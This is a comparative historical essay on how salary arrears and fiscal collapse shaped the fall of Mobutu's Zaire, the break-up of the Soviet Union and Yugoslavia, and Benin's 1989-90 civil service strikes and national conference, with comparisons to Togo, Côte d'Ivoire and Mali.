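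In 1996 Mobutu faced a foreign army. Rwandan officers planned and directed the campaign, and Rwandan troops helped to take at least four cities, including Kinshasa. Paul Kagame, then Rwanda's vice-president, admitted in July 1997 that his forces had led the offensive. Uganda backed the rebels, and Angola moved tanks and artillery to the border as the rebels approached the capital. Rwanda acted because the army and militias responsible for the genocide were raiding it from refugee camps in eastern Zaire, not because of anything to do with Zairian wages. Kagame had made clear since 1995 that he would deal with them if nobody else did.

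Mobutu had survived earlier invasions because other countries defended him. In March 1977 exiles attacked Shaba from Angola and routed his army. French planes brought in 1,500 Moroccan soldiers, who helped drive the attackers out. The exiles returned in 1978 and took the mining town of Kolwezi, and this time French and Belgian paratroopers intervened. These wars came shortly after Zaire defaulted on its foreign debts, but more than a decade before the payroll crash of the 1990s. Mobutu's army could not defend the country even when France was arming and training it.

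No such help came in 1996. France wanted to intervene, but its support for the old Rwandan regime had discredited it in the region, and it would not go in alone. The United States had come to see Mobutu as a threat to regional stability and wanted him replaced. In November the Rwandan army broke up the camps and hundreds of thousands of refugees went home, which removed the main humanitarian argument for sending troops. Mobutu was also seriously ill, so soldiers deciding whether to hold a town could see that he might not last much longer, even if they were paid.

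McNulty attributes the collapse to this combination of lost protectors, invasion and popular anger, and counts the state of the army as part of it. The events of 1977 support him, because the army could not fight then either, but Mobutu survived when foreign troops came to his rescue. Unpaid wages explain how fast the regime fell better than they explain why it fell. Rwanda had about 8 million people and Zaire about 45 million, and Kinshasa lies on the far side of a country roughly the size of Western Europe. The invaders could hardly have crossed it in seven months if Zaire's soldiers had stood their ground.

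Regular pay might therefore have kept Mobutu in power longer, provided that commanders had passed it on, but it is much less certain that it would have prevented his fall. The DSP had been treated better than the rest of the army and had crushed the 1993 mutiny, yet McNulty hardly mentions it among those who resisted the rebels. If even the DSP did little to stop them, paying everyone else would probably have only delayed the fall of Kinshasa.

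## The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia: federations that lost their revenue

Mobutu ran short of money because his mines failed and his donors left, whereas the central governments of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia lost revenue in 1991 when their own republics stopped handing over taxes. Both federations broke up, but the Soviet army stood aside while the Yugoslav People's Army (JNA, its local initials) fought a war in Croatia and ended up serving Serbia.

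### The Soviet deficit

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with a fairly small budget deficit. It more than tripled within two years, according to IMF, World Bank, OECD and EBRD's *The Economy of the USSR* (1990), a joint study for the leaders of the main industrial democracies. Its figures, as percentages of gross domestic product (GDP), are:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
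| 1985 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| 1986 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 6.2 |
| 1987 | 43.6 | 52.0 | 8.4 |
| 1988 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 9.2 |
| 1989 | 41.0 | 49.5 | 8.5 |
| 1990 (plan) | 42.8 | 50.6 | 7.9 |

Soviet government spending was about the same share of GDP in 1989 as in 1985, but revenue had fallen by more than six percentage points. Farm price support outside the budget raised the true deficit to 11% of GDP in 1988. The state bank, Gosbank, financed almost all of the deficit by creating money, and the money supply grew by 14–15% a year from 1987 to 1990.

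Because the state fixed most prices, much of this money led to shortages instead of inflation. By 1990 households and enterprises held an estimated 250 billion rubles they could find nothing to spend on. Shortages reduce what a wage can buy even when official prices barely move, so a Soviet officer could receive full pay on time and still be worse off.

Oil income fell too. The world price dropped sharply in 1986, Soviet production began to decline in 1989, and export volumes fell by nearly 20% in 1990. Trade with countries that paid in convertible currency went from a surplus of $8.3 billion in 1987 to a projected deficit of $5.7 billion in 1990. By the end of 1990 the government had enough foreign exchange for less than two months of imports from those countries and owed foreign suppliers more than $5 billion in late payments. The RAND researcher C. R. Neu writes in *Soviet International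 Finance in the Gorbachev Era* that Moscow was a first-class borrower when he began studying its finances in 1989, but could borrow only with guarantees from Western governments by the time he finished.

### Oil, policy or lobbies

Historians disagree about what ruined the budget. In *The Soviet Collapse*, Gaidar argues that the Soviet Union paid for imported grain with oil and borrowed when the oil price fell. Once private banks stopped lending, it needed loans from Western governments, which would not have lent to a leader who held the republics by force. On this account, the lack of money limited repression even though soldiers were still receiving their wages. Gaidar took charge of Russia's finances in November 1991 and helped take over what was left of the Union's, so he had some interest in presenting the Union as already bankrupt.

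Zubok (2021), in *Collapse*, puts more weight on Gorbachev's decisions and on his struggle with Boris Yeltsin, the leader of the Russian republic. One of those decisions was a campaign against drinking. According to a review of the book in *American Affairs*, Gorbachev restricted alcohol sales when alcohol taxes were an important source of revenue. In *The Struggle to Save the Soviet Economy* (2016), the historian Chris Miller argues that Gorbachev did not cut spending to match because the farm, energy and military-industrial lobbies were strong enough to block cuts, so he had to keep paying them with newly created money.

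According to budget figures in Keller (1992), in *Soviet Union and Republics*, the alcohol tax brought in about 8 billion rubles less in 1986 than in 1985, and foreign trade about 7 billion less. The campaign therefore did as much immediate damage to the budget as the fall in oil prices. The two losses account for roughly half of that year's increase in the deficit. Higher spending accounts for much of the rest, which supports Miller. Oil mattered more to the supply of foreign currency, because the government could replace the alcohol tax by creating rubles but needed dollars to buy grain.

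### How the republics took the taxes

Until the late 1980s, Moscow decided how much revenue each of the 15 republics could keep. Gorbachev's reforms gave the republics more control over enterprises and taxes, and the central government had no reliable way to make them pay their share. When Estonia could not balance its budget in 1990, it sent Moscow less.

Russia mattered most because it financed more than 55% of the Union's spending. In December 1990 Yeltsin cut its contribution for the following year by about 85%. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Economy in Peril as Russia Slashes Funding* (1990) reported that Gorbachev had warned the government would soon run out of money for soldiers and civil servants, among others. In January Russia and the Union compromised on 78 billion rubles, 27 billion less than the Union wanted. By late March, according to the Soviet finance minister, seven republics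 had failed to transfer taxes they owed, and Russia alone had withheld 66 billion rubles. Latvia agreed to pay about 8% of what Moscow had asked for.

The Union and Russia also competed for taxpayers. The Union set a 45% tax on most enterprise profits. Russia offered 38% to enterprises that moved to its jurisdiction, so Gorbachev lowered the Union rate to 35%. Russia then cut its rate to 32%, according to *Russian Federation*, an IMF study (Wolf, Berengaut and colleagues, 1992). The two governments competed over spending too, and after the Union promised higher pensions in 1990, Russia announced a more generous scheme.

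Keller sees this as a free-rider problem. If only one republic paid its taxes, the Union would still create money to cover its deficit, and that republic would suffer the same inflation and shortages as the rest. In the first quarter of 1991 the Union spent more than two and a half times what the republics sent it. In 1991 the republics transferred less than 40% of what they owed before the attempted coup in August, and almost nothing afterwards.

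Ukraine and Byelorussia had also set up their own customs services. The deficit of the late 1980s had other causes, but in 1991 the central government lost its revenue largely because it was already losing power over the republics.

### Living on Russia's credit

Gosbank, the Soviet central bank, funded the Union government for most of 1991. The Union's deficit reached about 320 billion rubles in the first ten months, and bank credit across the country grew by 97% during the year, up from 21% in 1990. Russia formally stopped all payments to the Union budget on 1 November.

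Later that month Gorbachev asked the Soviet parliament for 30 billion rubles to pay the salaries of the central ministries. The parliament, which Russia now dominated, refused, so Gorbachev had to ask Yeltsin. Yeltsin agreed, but also took over Gosbank's branches in Russia.

A second request, for 90.5 billion rubles, led to an actual stoppage. On 28 November the head of Gosbank, Viktor Gerashchenko, said the bank had only 3 billion rubles left, enough for a day or two, according to Interfax (2021). Gosbank stopped payments the next morning. The finance ministry announced that state employees in health care, education and culture would not receive their salaries, and a Russian news agency warned that army funding could also end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet State Bank Is Broke, Chairman Says*. Yeltsin first refused to lend the money, then reconsidered.

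The first Soviet employees to face a missed payday were mainly teachers, doctors and nurses, and only in the last weeks of the Union's existence. Inflation had affected them earlier, as pay in education, health and administration fell behind industrial wages. By official figures, the average industrial wage in Russia bought about a third more at the end of 1991 than in 1990, although shoppers could not always find goods at official prices. Russia could now choose which of the Union's employees and commitments to keep, and Soviet aid to the government in Kabul was among those it let lapse.

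### Solnick's bank run

Officials could abandon the Union while still being paid. Solnick argues in *Stealing the State* that Moscow had only weak control over them even before Gorbachev. Gorbachev's reforms then gave them more freedom to use the buildings, equipment and bank accounts they managed, and many began treating these as their own. Solnick's main cases include the military draft and the Communist youth league, whose officials turned its money and property into private businesses.

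Soviet officials faced a choice like that of depositors in a bank run, who rush to withdraw their money because they fear others will do so first, even if the bank could have survived had everyone waited. An official who left a state asset alone while colleagues took theirs might soon find that a new boss or a republic had claimed it.

Theft also became safer as it spread. If investigators can pursue 100 officials a year, each thief can expect an investigation when 100 are stealing, but the risk falls to 1% when 10,000 are. A central government can prevent theft from spreading this way as long as officials believe it will punish the first few cases, but Soviet officials no longer believed Moscow would.

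Some events of 1991 fit this account well. Ukraine's prime minister complained that Soviet ministries were turning their enterprises in Ukraine into joint-stock companies to keep the republic from taking them. By November autonomous corporations and shady firms controlled many oil exports, and the income was not reaching the finance ministry. Soviet diplomats were quietly asking the Russian foreign ministry for jobs. Zubok describes KGB officers drinking vodka, burning their papers and waiting to see what would happen. Many looked for work in private security.

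Solnick therefore reverses part of the usual causal chain. Officials took assets while the state was still paying them, which helped to empty the treasury. Higher salaries might have done little to stop them, since a share of an oil company was worth more than any government wage.

The bank run explains less about the republics themselves. Baltic leaders wanted independence and would probably have left even a solvent Union if they could. Yeltsin wanted to control the state as well as its assets. Nagy-Mohacsi and Blejer (2022) stress how unusual it was for Russia, the core of the empire, to side with the secessionists. Gaidar, Yeltsin's economic minister, saw the other republics as a potential burden on Russia's budget and an obstacle to reform.

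### The army in August 1991

On 19 August 1991 the heads of the army, the KGB and the police tried to take power from Gorbachev. They acted the day before he and several republics were due to sign a treaty that would have further weakened the Union, including its control of taxes. The plotters' institutions depended on the Union budget, so money was part of what they stood to lose.

There is no sign that the army had missed a payroll by then, but officers had a serious grievance over housing. The army was bringing hundreds of thousands of soldiers back from eastern Europe, and well over 100,000 military families had no home of their own. Germany had agreed to pay for new flats, which would take years to build.

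Officers with this grievance could have taken either side. Those who blamed Gorbachev for the withdrawal might have supported the plotters, who promised to restore order, while others might have held the plotters responsible for failing to house them. Troops and tanks entered Moscow as ordered, but members of the KGB's Alfa unit balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the defence minister withdrew the troops after three civilians died.

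Fear of taking the blame offers a better explanation. Soldiers had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and politicians in Moscow had avoided responsibility both times. In August, officers had no clear written order to shoot and no confidence that the plotters would win. Some also objected to using the army against Russians. Officers with adequate housing would have had the same reasons.

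For some commanders, money was secondary. *Coup de Grace* (Mandelbaum, 1992) describes the suicide of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Gorbachev's military adviser, three days after the coup collapsed. He wrote in a note that everything he had worked for was being destroyed.

### Why the army accepted the end of the Union

Pay mattered more over the following months. On 4 November the new defence minister, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, told Gorbachev and the republican leaders that the army was short of recruits and money and that the republics were pulling it apart. The Union could no longer afford to maintain its troops in eastern Germany. Shaposhnikov also warned of illegal arms sales.

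Soviet officers in Ukraine gained another possible employer when President Leonid Kravchuk set out to turn the Soviet forces there into a national army and doubled their pay. Yeltsin told his ministers that this was "a powerful political move" and asked why an army paid mostly from Russian taxes should remain under Gorbachev's command. Retail prices in Russia were on average 90% higher in 1991 than in 1990. If Ukrainian prices rose as fast and officers had received no other raise, doubling their pay did little more than make up for inflation. The raise may still have mattered as a sign that Ukraine meant to look after them.

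More than 90% of Ukrainian voters supported independence on 1 December. A week later the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Gorbachev and Yeltsin each met senior commanders over the next few days. Gorbachev could offer them little, while Yeltsin promised a large pay rise, and the commanders made no attempt to save the Union. In January Ukraine asked the officers on its territory to swear an oath of loyalty, and most did, including many ethnic Russians.

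The officers were choosing between employers, and only the republics had money, but pay was not their only reason to accept the change. The failed coup had discredited or removed the commanders most willing to intervene, and Shaposhnikov had opposed the coup. The republics also promised to keep a joint military command, so officers could hope the army would survive under another name. Yeltsin's promise was less reliable than it seemed, since Russia itself fell far behind on military pay later in the decade.

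Gorbachev would probably have lost power even if the Union had met every payroll. He would have needed force to keep Ukraine, and in November he had blocked Yeltsin's attempt to use it against separatists in Chechnya. A solvent Union might have lasted longer, but it needed Russia's cooperation to become solvent, and Yeltsin wanted to replace the Union.

### The Marković stabilisation

Yugoslavia's crisis began with much faster inflation. Prices were rising at an annual rate of 800–900% for most of 1989 and more than 1,000% by the end of the year, according to *The Transformation of Yugoslav Politics*. That December the federal prime minister, Ante Marković, introduced a new dinar at seven to the German mark, restricted money creation and froze wages for six months. Inflation had almost stopped by the summer of 1990.

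The plan needed six republics to cooperate, each with its own national bank. All six held elections during 1990, and in the second half of the year wages rose quickly and prices began to climb again. A republic's government could win votes at home by spending more, while the resulting inflation spread across the whole country.

Serbia went much further. On 28 December 1990 its parliament secretly ordered the Serbian national bank to issue about $1.4 billion in credit, according to the Mises Institute. The federal government found out on 7 January. The Cato Institute's *World's Greatest Unreported Hyperinflation* puts the sum at more than half the new money Yugoslavia's central bank had planned to create in 1991. Serbia's banks could spend these dinars anywhere in Yugoslavia, so Serbia gained the seigniorage at the expense of everyone who held the currency.

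The economist Steve Hanke says that the credit went to friends of Serbia's president, Slobodan Milošević. Serbia had just held an election and had wages and pensions to pay, so some of it probably reached workers and pensioners too. Hanke also argues that the theft hardened Slovenia's and Croatia's resolve to leave. It may have, but Slovenes had already voted for independence on 23 December, five days before the secret order.

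### The army misses a payroll

By February 1991 only Bosnia-Hercegovina was paying its full share to the federal government. Its daily revenue had fallen to a third of the usual 600 million dinars, and the republics' arrears stood at 40 billion dinars, or $2.86 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Slovenia to Cut Support for Federal Government* (1991). Serbia's secret credit equaled about half of these arrears.

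The Yugoslav People's Army (JNA), with nearly 200,000 troops, could not meet its payroll. It took almost two-thirds of the federal budget, so the government could not have protected it by cutting other spending. Its share would have been about half under budget proposals made in April, while a critic in Vreme News Digest Agency put it at 86% under a later proposal.

Rumours spread that the army would impose military rule on the republics that refused to pay. In March the defence minister, General Veljko Kadijević, asked Yugoslavia's collective presidency to declare a state of emergency. The presidency refused, and the army did not seize power. According to the formal models, a sudden shortfall like this one should encourage a coup, but a coup would not have solved the problem because the generals would still have had to collect taxes in Slovenia and Croatia, probably by force.

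The missed payroll did not lead to a long period without pay. By mid-September the federal government had collected only 42 billion of the 88.5 billion dinars it expected, but the army had raised around 50 billion, partly from the federal treasury and partly from newly issued money, according to Vreme News Digest Agency's *Financing the Military* (1991). The army's planned budget was 68 billion for the whole year, or about 48 billion by mid-September, so in nominal terms it got roughly what it would have received in peacetime.

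Inflation was well above the 30–35% the government had planned for, so those dinars bought less and officers' salaries lost value. The army also had a war to pay for. Vreme News Digest Agency's *Converting the Army* calls the planned 68 billion dinars ridiculous next to the eventual cost of the fighting, and reports that the mint was by then paying the army's expenses. People in Belgrade watched military vehicles arrive at the central bank every day.

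### How the army came to depend on Serbia

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June 1991. The federal army fought briefly in Slovenia, agreed to withdraw, and was soon fighting a much larger war in Croatia. It could no longer expect taxes from either republic, and its remaining money came from the central bank in Belgrade and from the republics that still recognized the federation, above all Serbia.

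Kadijević wanted to make this dependence official. Peščanik quotes the diary of Borisav Jović, Serbia's member of the presidency, who recorded Kadijević's demand that Serbia and Montenegro take over the army's "command, financing, the war and everything else". Jović and his colleagues resisted because they thought Serbia would lose military and political advantages if the army gave up its Yugoslav name.

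The diary supports the idea that the army needed a new paymaster, but Kadijević's main complaint was that the army would lose without better motivation and mobilisation. Serbian reservists were refusing to go to the front, and regular wages would not have answered every objection. Vreme's *Spomenik neznanom dezerteru* reports that one reservist from Valjevo told a general they would come as soon as somebody attacked Serbia.

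The historian Marko Attila Hoare dates Serbia's control of the army to before the worst of the fiscal crisis. That control became formal on 3 October 1991, when the four Serbian and Montenegrin members of the presidency began giving the army orders on their own. But Hoare argues on YU Historija that General Kadijević had begun to favour these members during 1990–91, although he legally answered to the whole presidency. If he made this choice before February 1991, the missed payroll could have strengthened it but not caused it.

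Susan Woodward's *Balkan Tragedy* (1995) gives the economic crisis a larger role. She argues that foreign debt and austerity set the republics against one another over a shrinking budget, and that a weakened federal government could no longer settle their disputes. The army was one of the largest recipients of federal money, so it had an institutional reason to fight for a common state. Critics reply that she understates the choices of nationalist leaders, especially Milošević, and that many indebted countries have gone through austerity without a civil war.

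The army's ethnic make-up supports the critics. Serbs made up roughly 60% of the officers but little more than a third of the population. The payroll crisis affected officers of every nationality, yet those who left during 1991 were disproportionately Slovenes and Croats, so nationality explains who left better than pay does. Some may also have left out of fear, since a Croat officer who stayed might have had to shell his home town, and one who left too late might have faced suspicion in Croatia.

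Money helps explain why the army could not remain a Yugoslav force for long. Even a general with no sympathy for Serbian nationalism would have needed fuel, recruits and wages, and by the autumn only Belgrade could provide enough of them for a war. If Slovenia and Croatia had kept paying, the army might have stayed independent of Serbia for longer. This probably would not have saved the federation, because both republics were already preparing to leave.

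### Why one army fought and the other stood aside

Each army ended up under a republic that could still finance it and was home to the largest group of its officers. Yeltsin wanted to dissolve the Union and take control of its assets. In November 1991 he and Kravchuk affirmed respect for each other's territory, and Yeltsin called Crimea "the sovereign business of the Ukrainian state". Milošević, by contrast, wanted to keep the Serb-populated parts of Croatia and Bosnia under Belgrade's control, which required an army willing to fight for them.

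Russia could have made similar claims. Gorbachev's aide Georgy Shakhnazarov wanted Moscow to declare that Crimea, the Donbass and southern Ukraine were historically Russian and that it would not give them up if Ukraine left. Russian politicians had also raised the question of Crimea. If Yeltsin had adopted this policy, he might have used the same pay rise to recruit officers for a war. But nuclear weapons on both sides made such a war far more dangerous, and Yeltsin needed Western recognition and loans.

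The Soviet and Yugoslav armies had also learned different lessons from recent events. Soviet commanders had watched a coup fail and its leaders go to prison. The JNA had already lost in Slovenia. By September its garrisons in Croatia were under siege, which meant many of its officers were fighting to rescue colleagues. Armed groups on both sides had been preparing for months. Croatia had bought 30,000 assault rifles from Hungary, although Hungary said it had delivered only a third of them.

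## Benin and its neighbours: civil service strikes and national conferences, 1989–1991

In Benin, a West African country of about 4.5 million people, the unpaid employees who mattered most were mostly teachers and clerks, whereas in Zaire and Yugoslavia they were armed. General Mathieu Kérékou had ruled Benin since a coup in 1972 and had declared the country Marxist-Leninist in 1974. His government fell months behind on civil service pay in 1988, and its employees spent much of 1989 on strike. In February 1990 a national conference took away most of his powers.

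### A government that could not print money

The central bank that issued Benin's currency, the CFA franc, also served Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali, Niger, Senegal and Togo. Fifty CFA francs bought one French franc. No member could create money on its own, and the bank's rules capped lending to each government at a fifth of its previous year's tax revenue. Kérékou therefore could not print money to pay his soldiers, as Mobutu could.

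The shared currency also meant that salary arrears kept their value. If prices rise 3% a year, a wage paid six months late buys only about 1.5% less than one paid on time. At Zaire's 1991 inflation rate of roughly 36% a month, it would buy 84% less. A Beninese teacher owed six months' salary therefore had a claim worth nearly six months' real pay, which was enough to justify striking to recover it.

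Benin's government had long depended on customs duties and taxes on goods passing through to Nigeria, according to *Action collective et transition politique en Afrique*, by the political scientist Richard Banégas, which is based on fieldwork in 1994. The government spent much of this income on jobs. The civil service grew from about 12,000 people to 49,000 in roughly ten years, partly because the state automatically hired university graduates who might otherwise have joined the opposition. When revenue fell, the government had four times as many people to pay. By 1989 it was spending almost twice what it collected, according to *Decline, Destitution and the Transition to Democracy*, a chapter of a student thesis (Soble 2007).

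The country's three state banks could not help, because by 1988 they could no longer pay their depositors. One of them, the Banque Commerciale du Bénin, had lost 43 times its capital. In September 1988 an independent newspaper, *Tam-Tam Express*, made the failure public, and much of the blame fell on Mohammed Amadou Cissé, Kérékou's marabout, or religious adviser. The government restricted withdrawals and then stopped them. PBS's *Hopes On The Horizon* dates a freeze on all bank accounts to May 1989. Civil servants could not draw on their savings while they waited for their wages.

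The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Beninese campaign for economic justice and democracy*, a chronology built from news reports, says teachers and officials had not been paid for September to December 1988, while Banégas puts civil service arrears at six to eight months. Four months is the safer figure for January 1989, because the strikers demanded four months' pay and the arrears grew later in the year.

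### The strikes of 1989

On 31 December 1988 Kérékou announced a smaller wage bill and a hiring freeze. Strikes began on 9 January in the schools of Cotonou, the largest city, and Porto-Novo, the capital. Students, whose grants were also four months late, soon closed the university. By 19 January Finance Ministry officials had joined, some staying at home and others going to their offices but refusing to work. The only legal union federation asked its members to give up three months of unpaid wages, but they ignored it.

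On 23 January protesters in Porto-Novo burned portraits of Kérékou and looted government buildings. Soble says they had set out to rob the treasury of the grants and salaries it owed. The next day the defence ministry announced that troops would fire without warning on any gathering in the street. The government also told the banks to prepare wages for October and November. On 2 February it dismissed every striking civil servant and began hiring unemployed graduates in their place. A week later Nigeria agreed to help pay the arrears, and most teachers and officials went back to work.

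The sums were small by international standards. The minimum wage was about $40 a month, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1989*. At that rate, four months' pay for 50,000 government employees would have cost about $8 million. Most of them earned more, so the actual cost was higher, but one foreign donor could still make a large difference.

The government never cleared the debt. In March it announced cuts in allowances that it had agreed with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Teachers soon struck again, demanding three months of arrears, the release of arrested colleagues and an end to a 50% cut in allowances. In May the government promised to pay current wages regularly but still refused to pay those owed for 1988. By late July most of the country's 22,000 teachers and most of its 50,000 government employees were on strike. Banégas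 counts 13 of 16 ministries at a standstill. The government then cancelled the school year, which allowed it to stop paying teachers until October.

In September the government offered three months of arrears if teachers returned on 2 October. By 23 October they had ended their strike, but they threatened to resume it if the money had not come by 8 December. By the end of November the government had paid neither the arrears nor their wages for the first month back.

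On 7 December 1989 the regime abandoned Marxism-Leninism and promised a prime minister and a national conference. The strike went ahead the next day. On 11 December some 40,000 people demonstrated, many of them demanding that Kérékou leave, and police killed two. By 3 January 1990 the state had paid only two of the six months' pay it owed.

Most strikers had returned to work in February because of Nigerian money, and again in September because the government promised to pay their arrears. Kérékou could probably have ended the wage dispute in early 1989 by paying in full. By December he had broken several promises, and strikers had little reason to believe another. Many now wanted a different government to control the treasury.

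### The conference takes power

Kérékou had held conferences before to quiet his critics, but these had restricted membership and a narrow agenda, according to *Bénin and the National Conference*. He evidently hoped to repeat this. The first seating plan gave his party 15 seats and all the other parties two. Protests forced the organizers to change the plan, but they still expected groups close to the government, including 76 delegates for farmers and craftsmen, to form a majority. Opposition leaders quietly used personal contacts to win over many of these delegates.

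The conference opened in Cotonou on 19 February 1990. Freedom House's *Enabling Environments for Civic Movements and the Dynamics of Democratic Transition* (2008) gives the number of delegates as 488, the number on the preparatory committee's list, while Banégas gives 493. On the first day one delegate urged the others not to hesitate, because the strikes supported them and would continue after the conference. Kérékou insisted that they had come to discuss the economy. On 25 February the delegates declared the conference sovereign, which made its decisions binding on him.

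The delegates suspended the constitution and chose Nicéphore Soglo as prime minister. Kérékou remained president but lost most of his powers, including control of the defence ministry. Soglo promised the strikers their wages for January and February, and on 15 March they agreed to return to work. He defeated Kérékou in a presidential election a year later. The Global Nonviolent Action Database could not establish how much of the old arrears the state paid.

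### Whether the army had been paid

According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the government had paid much of the military by late January 1989, but not the strikers. Soble writes that most military salaries, like those of civil servants, were up to two years late that month. Her source appears to be a *Le Monde* article of 26 January with a headline about the government's agreement to pay salary arrears.

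Ordinary soldiers probably missed some pay in 1988, and the government paid them first when the strikes began. Banégas describes members of the security forces demanding their pay in January, and says the government accused them of "passive complicity" in the Porto-Novo riot. The US State Department also lists some military personnel among the protesters. Two years of arrears seems unlikely to have been typical, because the civilian strikers were asking for only four months. Kérékou's presidential guard, by contrast, was well armed and well paid.

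Soldiers still used force when their pay was late. They fired on strikers at a sugar factory in Savè in January 1989, killing at least one, and broke up marches in the cities. But Benin's armed forces had only about 4,000 members and could not teach classes or do the work of 13 ministries. The State Department reports that the government did not suppress the strikes themselves because opposition was so broad.

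Kérékou also had reason to doubt his army. Banégas counts six coup attempts between March and October 1988. Soble, citing Nwajiaku's *The National Conferences in Benin and Togo Revisited*, says cuts in military spending and housing allowances nearly caused a coup that year. Paying soldiers in January 1989 may have kept them from joining the strikers, but it did not make them willing to fight for him.

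The greatest danger to the conference came on the night of 24 February. An officer told Léopold Dossou, a union leader who was helping to chair it, that tanks surrounded the hotel and that the delegates would not leave alive unless they backed down. Dossou threatened a revolution in reply. Archbishop Isidore de Souza, who presided over the conference, talked Kérékou out of closing it. The political scientist Morency-Laflamme cites an estimate that 90% of military personnel had stopped supporting Kérékou by about this time. The figure looks too exact, since nobody could have measured it, but Banégas agrees that Kérékou had lost much of the army.

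The guard stayed loyal, so Kérékou might still have found men willing to attack the delegates. Poor pay helps explain why he could not count on the rest of the army, but not why he held the guard back. One possible reason is that the guard needed wages too, and foreign donors were by then paying much of the state's wage bill.

### How donors used the payroll

A government that has run out of money and cannot create more faces a new crisis every payday. In Benin, this gave donors repeated opportunities to ask for concessions. In June 1989 the government signed agreements with the IMF and the World Bank that committed it to austerity. In late August, under pressure from donors and hoping for more aid, it freed political prisoners. France suspended financial and diplomatic support, according to Freedom House. The government was negotiating with donors in the days before it abandoned Marxism-Leninism.

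The money followed within two weeks. On 20 December the finance minister announced that the country's "partners in development" would pay the 1989 salaries, but he did not mention those from 1988. He also had to ask the ministry's staff to end their strike, because nobody else could process the payments.

This sequence suggests that donors funded wages in exchange for reform, although it does not prove that they required the conference. France recommended one, according to *When history cannot wait*. Donors had also helped cause the strikes, because the allowance cuts that angered civil servants in March were part of the IMF programme.

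### Togo, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali

Three other countries that used the CFA franc faced protests in the same years. Like Benin, they could not print money, so the currency cannot explain why events there took a different course.

Neighbouring Togo had almost twice Benin's revenue in the late 1980s and earned about 40% of its foreign exchange from phosphate mining. President Gnassingbé Eyadéma also spent more than his agreements with the IMF allowed. Under one programme he overspent by 3.5% of national output, partly on a presidential aircraft, new market halls and the security forces. The IMF criticized the overspending but kept lending.

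Eyadéma could therefore raise pay when Kérékou was cutting it. Soble says that Eyadéma gave the army a 5% raise and an interest-free salary advance just before Togo's national conference. Heilbrunn, in *Social Origins of National Conferences in Benin and Togo* (1993), says that the advance went to all workers and marked the ruling party's twentieth anniversary. Heilbrunn is probably right, since he relies on a magazine report from April 1990. The conference did not meet until July 1991, so the raise was not a last-minute bribe to soldiers, though Soble reports other military raises in the same period.

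Togo's conference also declared itself sovereign and gave most of Eyadéma's powers to a prime minister, Joseph Kokou Koffigoh. But Eyadéma kept control of the army. Soldiers occupied the radio and television station on 1 October 1991 and tried to seize Koffigoh a week later. In late November they took up positions across the capital and then bombarded Koffigoh's residence. They demanded that Eyadéma get all his powers back. Koffigoh asked France for protection, but it did not intervene.

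Regular pay was only one reason Togo's soldiers stayed loyal. Morency-Laflamme argues that Eyadéma had filled the army with loyalists who would lose their careers if he fell, whereas Kérékou, in Benin, had divided his forces against one another and left some officers free to make deals with the opposition. Togo's conference also threatened the army by calling for the retirement of many senior officers, the arrest of some and a complete overhaul of recruitment. Even well-paid soldiers in Benin might have turned on a conference that made such demands.

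In Côte d'Ivoire, the government of President Félix Houphouët-Boigny announced deep cuts in public salaries in early 1990. Teachers, students and civil servants protested, and the government withdrew the cuts. It legalized opposition parties that spring but refused to hold a national conference. When conscripts seized Abidjan's airport in May over their terms of service, Houphouët-Boigny made concessions to them too. He won a presidential election in October.

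Banégas cites the political scientist Didier Bigo's view that wage protests threatened the Ivorian regime less than riots did, because the regime could negotiate over wages, but thinks Benin shows the opposite. The two cases are compatible if a government can easily settle wage demands only while it can find the money. Houphouët-Boigny could restore salaries by cancelling a decree, whereas Kérékou owed months of wages and had nothing to pay them with.

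Mali's President Moussa Traoré used force against protesters. In March 1991 soldiers killed more than a hundred people during protests in Bamako, the capital, and unions called a general strike. On 26 March officers led by Lieutenant Colonel Amadou Toumani Touré arrested Traoré. A national conference met that summer, after the regime had fallen, and the officers handed power to an elected president in 1992. The officers acted within days of the killings, so the killings are a more likely trigger than any grievance over pay. Mali's example also suggests that Kérékou risked being overthrown by his own army if he ordered it to fire on Benin's conference.

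### How much the arrears explain

Soble makes the strongest case that unpaid wages drove the protests. She finds that every report in *Le Monde* on Beninese strikes and protests between January 1987 and July 1990 centred on unpaid salaries, and argues that everyone who took to the streets depended on a government salary, grant or stipend. Banégas accepts that students and civil servants began the movement, but describes a much wider one by December that included motorcycle taxi drivers, market women and villagers who had no state wages. Arrears explain the start of the strikes better than their growth into a campaign to remove the president.

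Accusations of corruption help to explain why demands for pay became demands for a new regime. In August 1989 teachers asked the government to bring back money invested abroad as well as to pay their wages. Like the mutineers who blamed their generals, they believed someone had taken the money. Banégas thinks such accusations contributed much to the change, and cites a comparative study by Michael Bratton and Nicolas van de Walle that found the same in most of the African countries it covered. Their later book, *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997), gives domestic political institutions more weight than either economic decline or foreign pressure.

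Heilbrunn also emphasizes institutions, arguing that Africa's national conferences would have been inconceivable without the unions, voluntary associations and new parties that organized the protests. Benin's unions had helped to bring down its first president in 1963. Under Kérékou they belonged to the official federation. The last strike before 1989 was in 1975, and the government crushed it after three days. In August 1989 one teachers' union broke away from the federation, and strikers in other sectors set up their own committees.

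These committees and the banned Communist Party of Dahomey help explain how people with no wages could strike for months. The party organized many of the strikes and, according to witnesses Banégas interviewed, sometimes attacked reluctant students with acid. Some strikers may have been more afraid of the organizers than angry about their pay. But organization alone was not enough. *National and Constitutional Conferences* warns that civil society in Africa is fragile and succeeds only when its aims coincide with those of other forces in the country. Togo's unions and associations also won a sovereign conference, but the army then took back most of what they had gained.

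Togo also shows that a ruler could be forced into a conference without a payroll crisis like Benin's. By then Benin's example had spread, so later oppositions could demand a conference whether or not the state owed them wages. Nwajiaku counts as many as seven national conferences in French-speaking Africa between February 1990 and January 1993.

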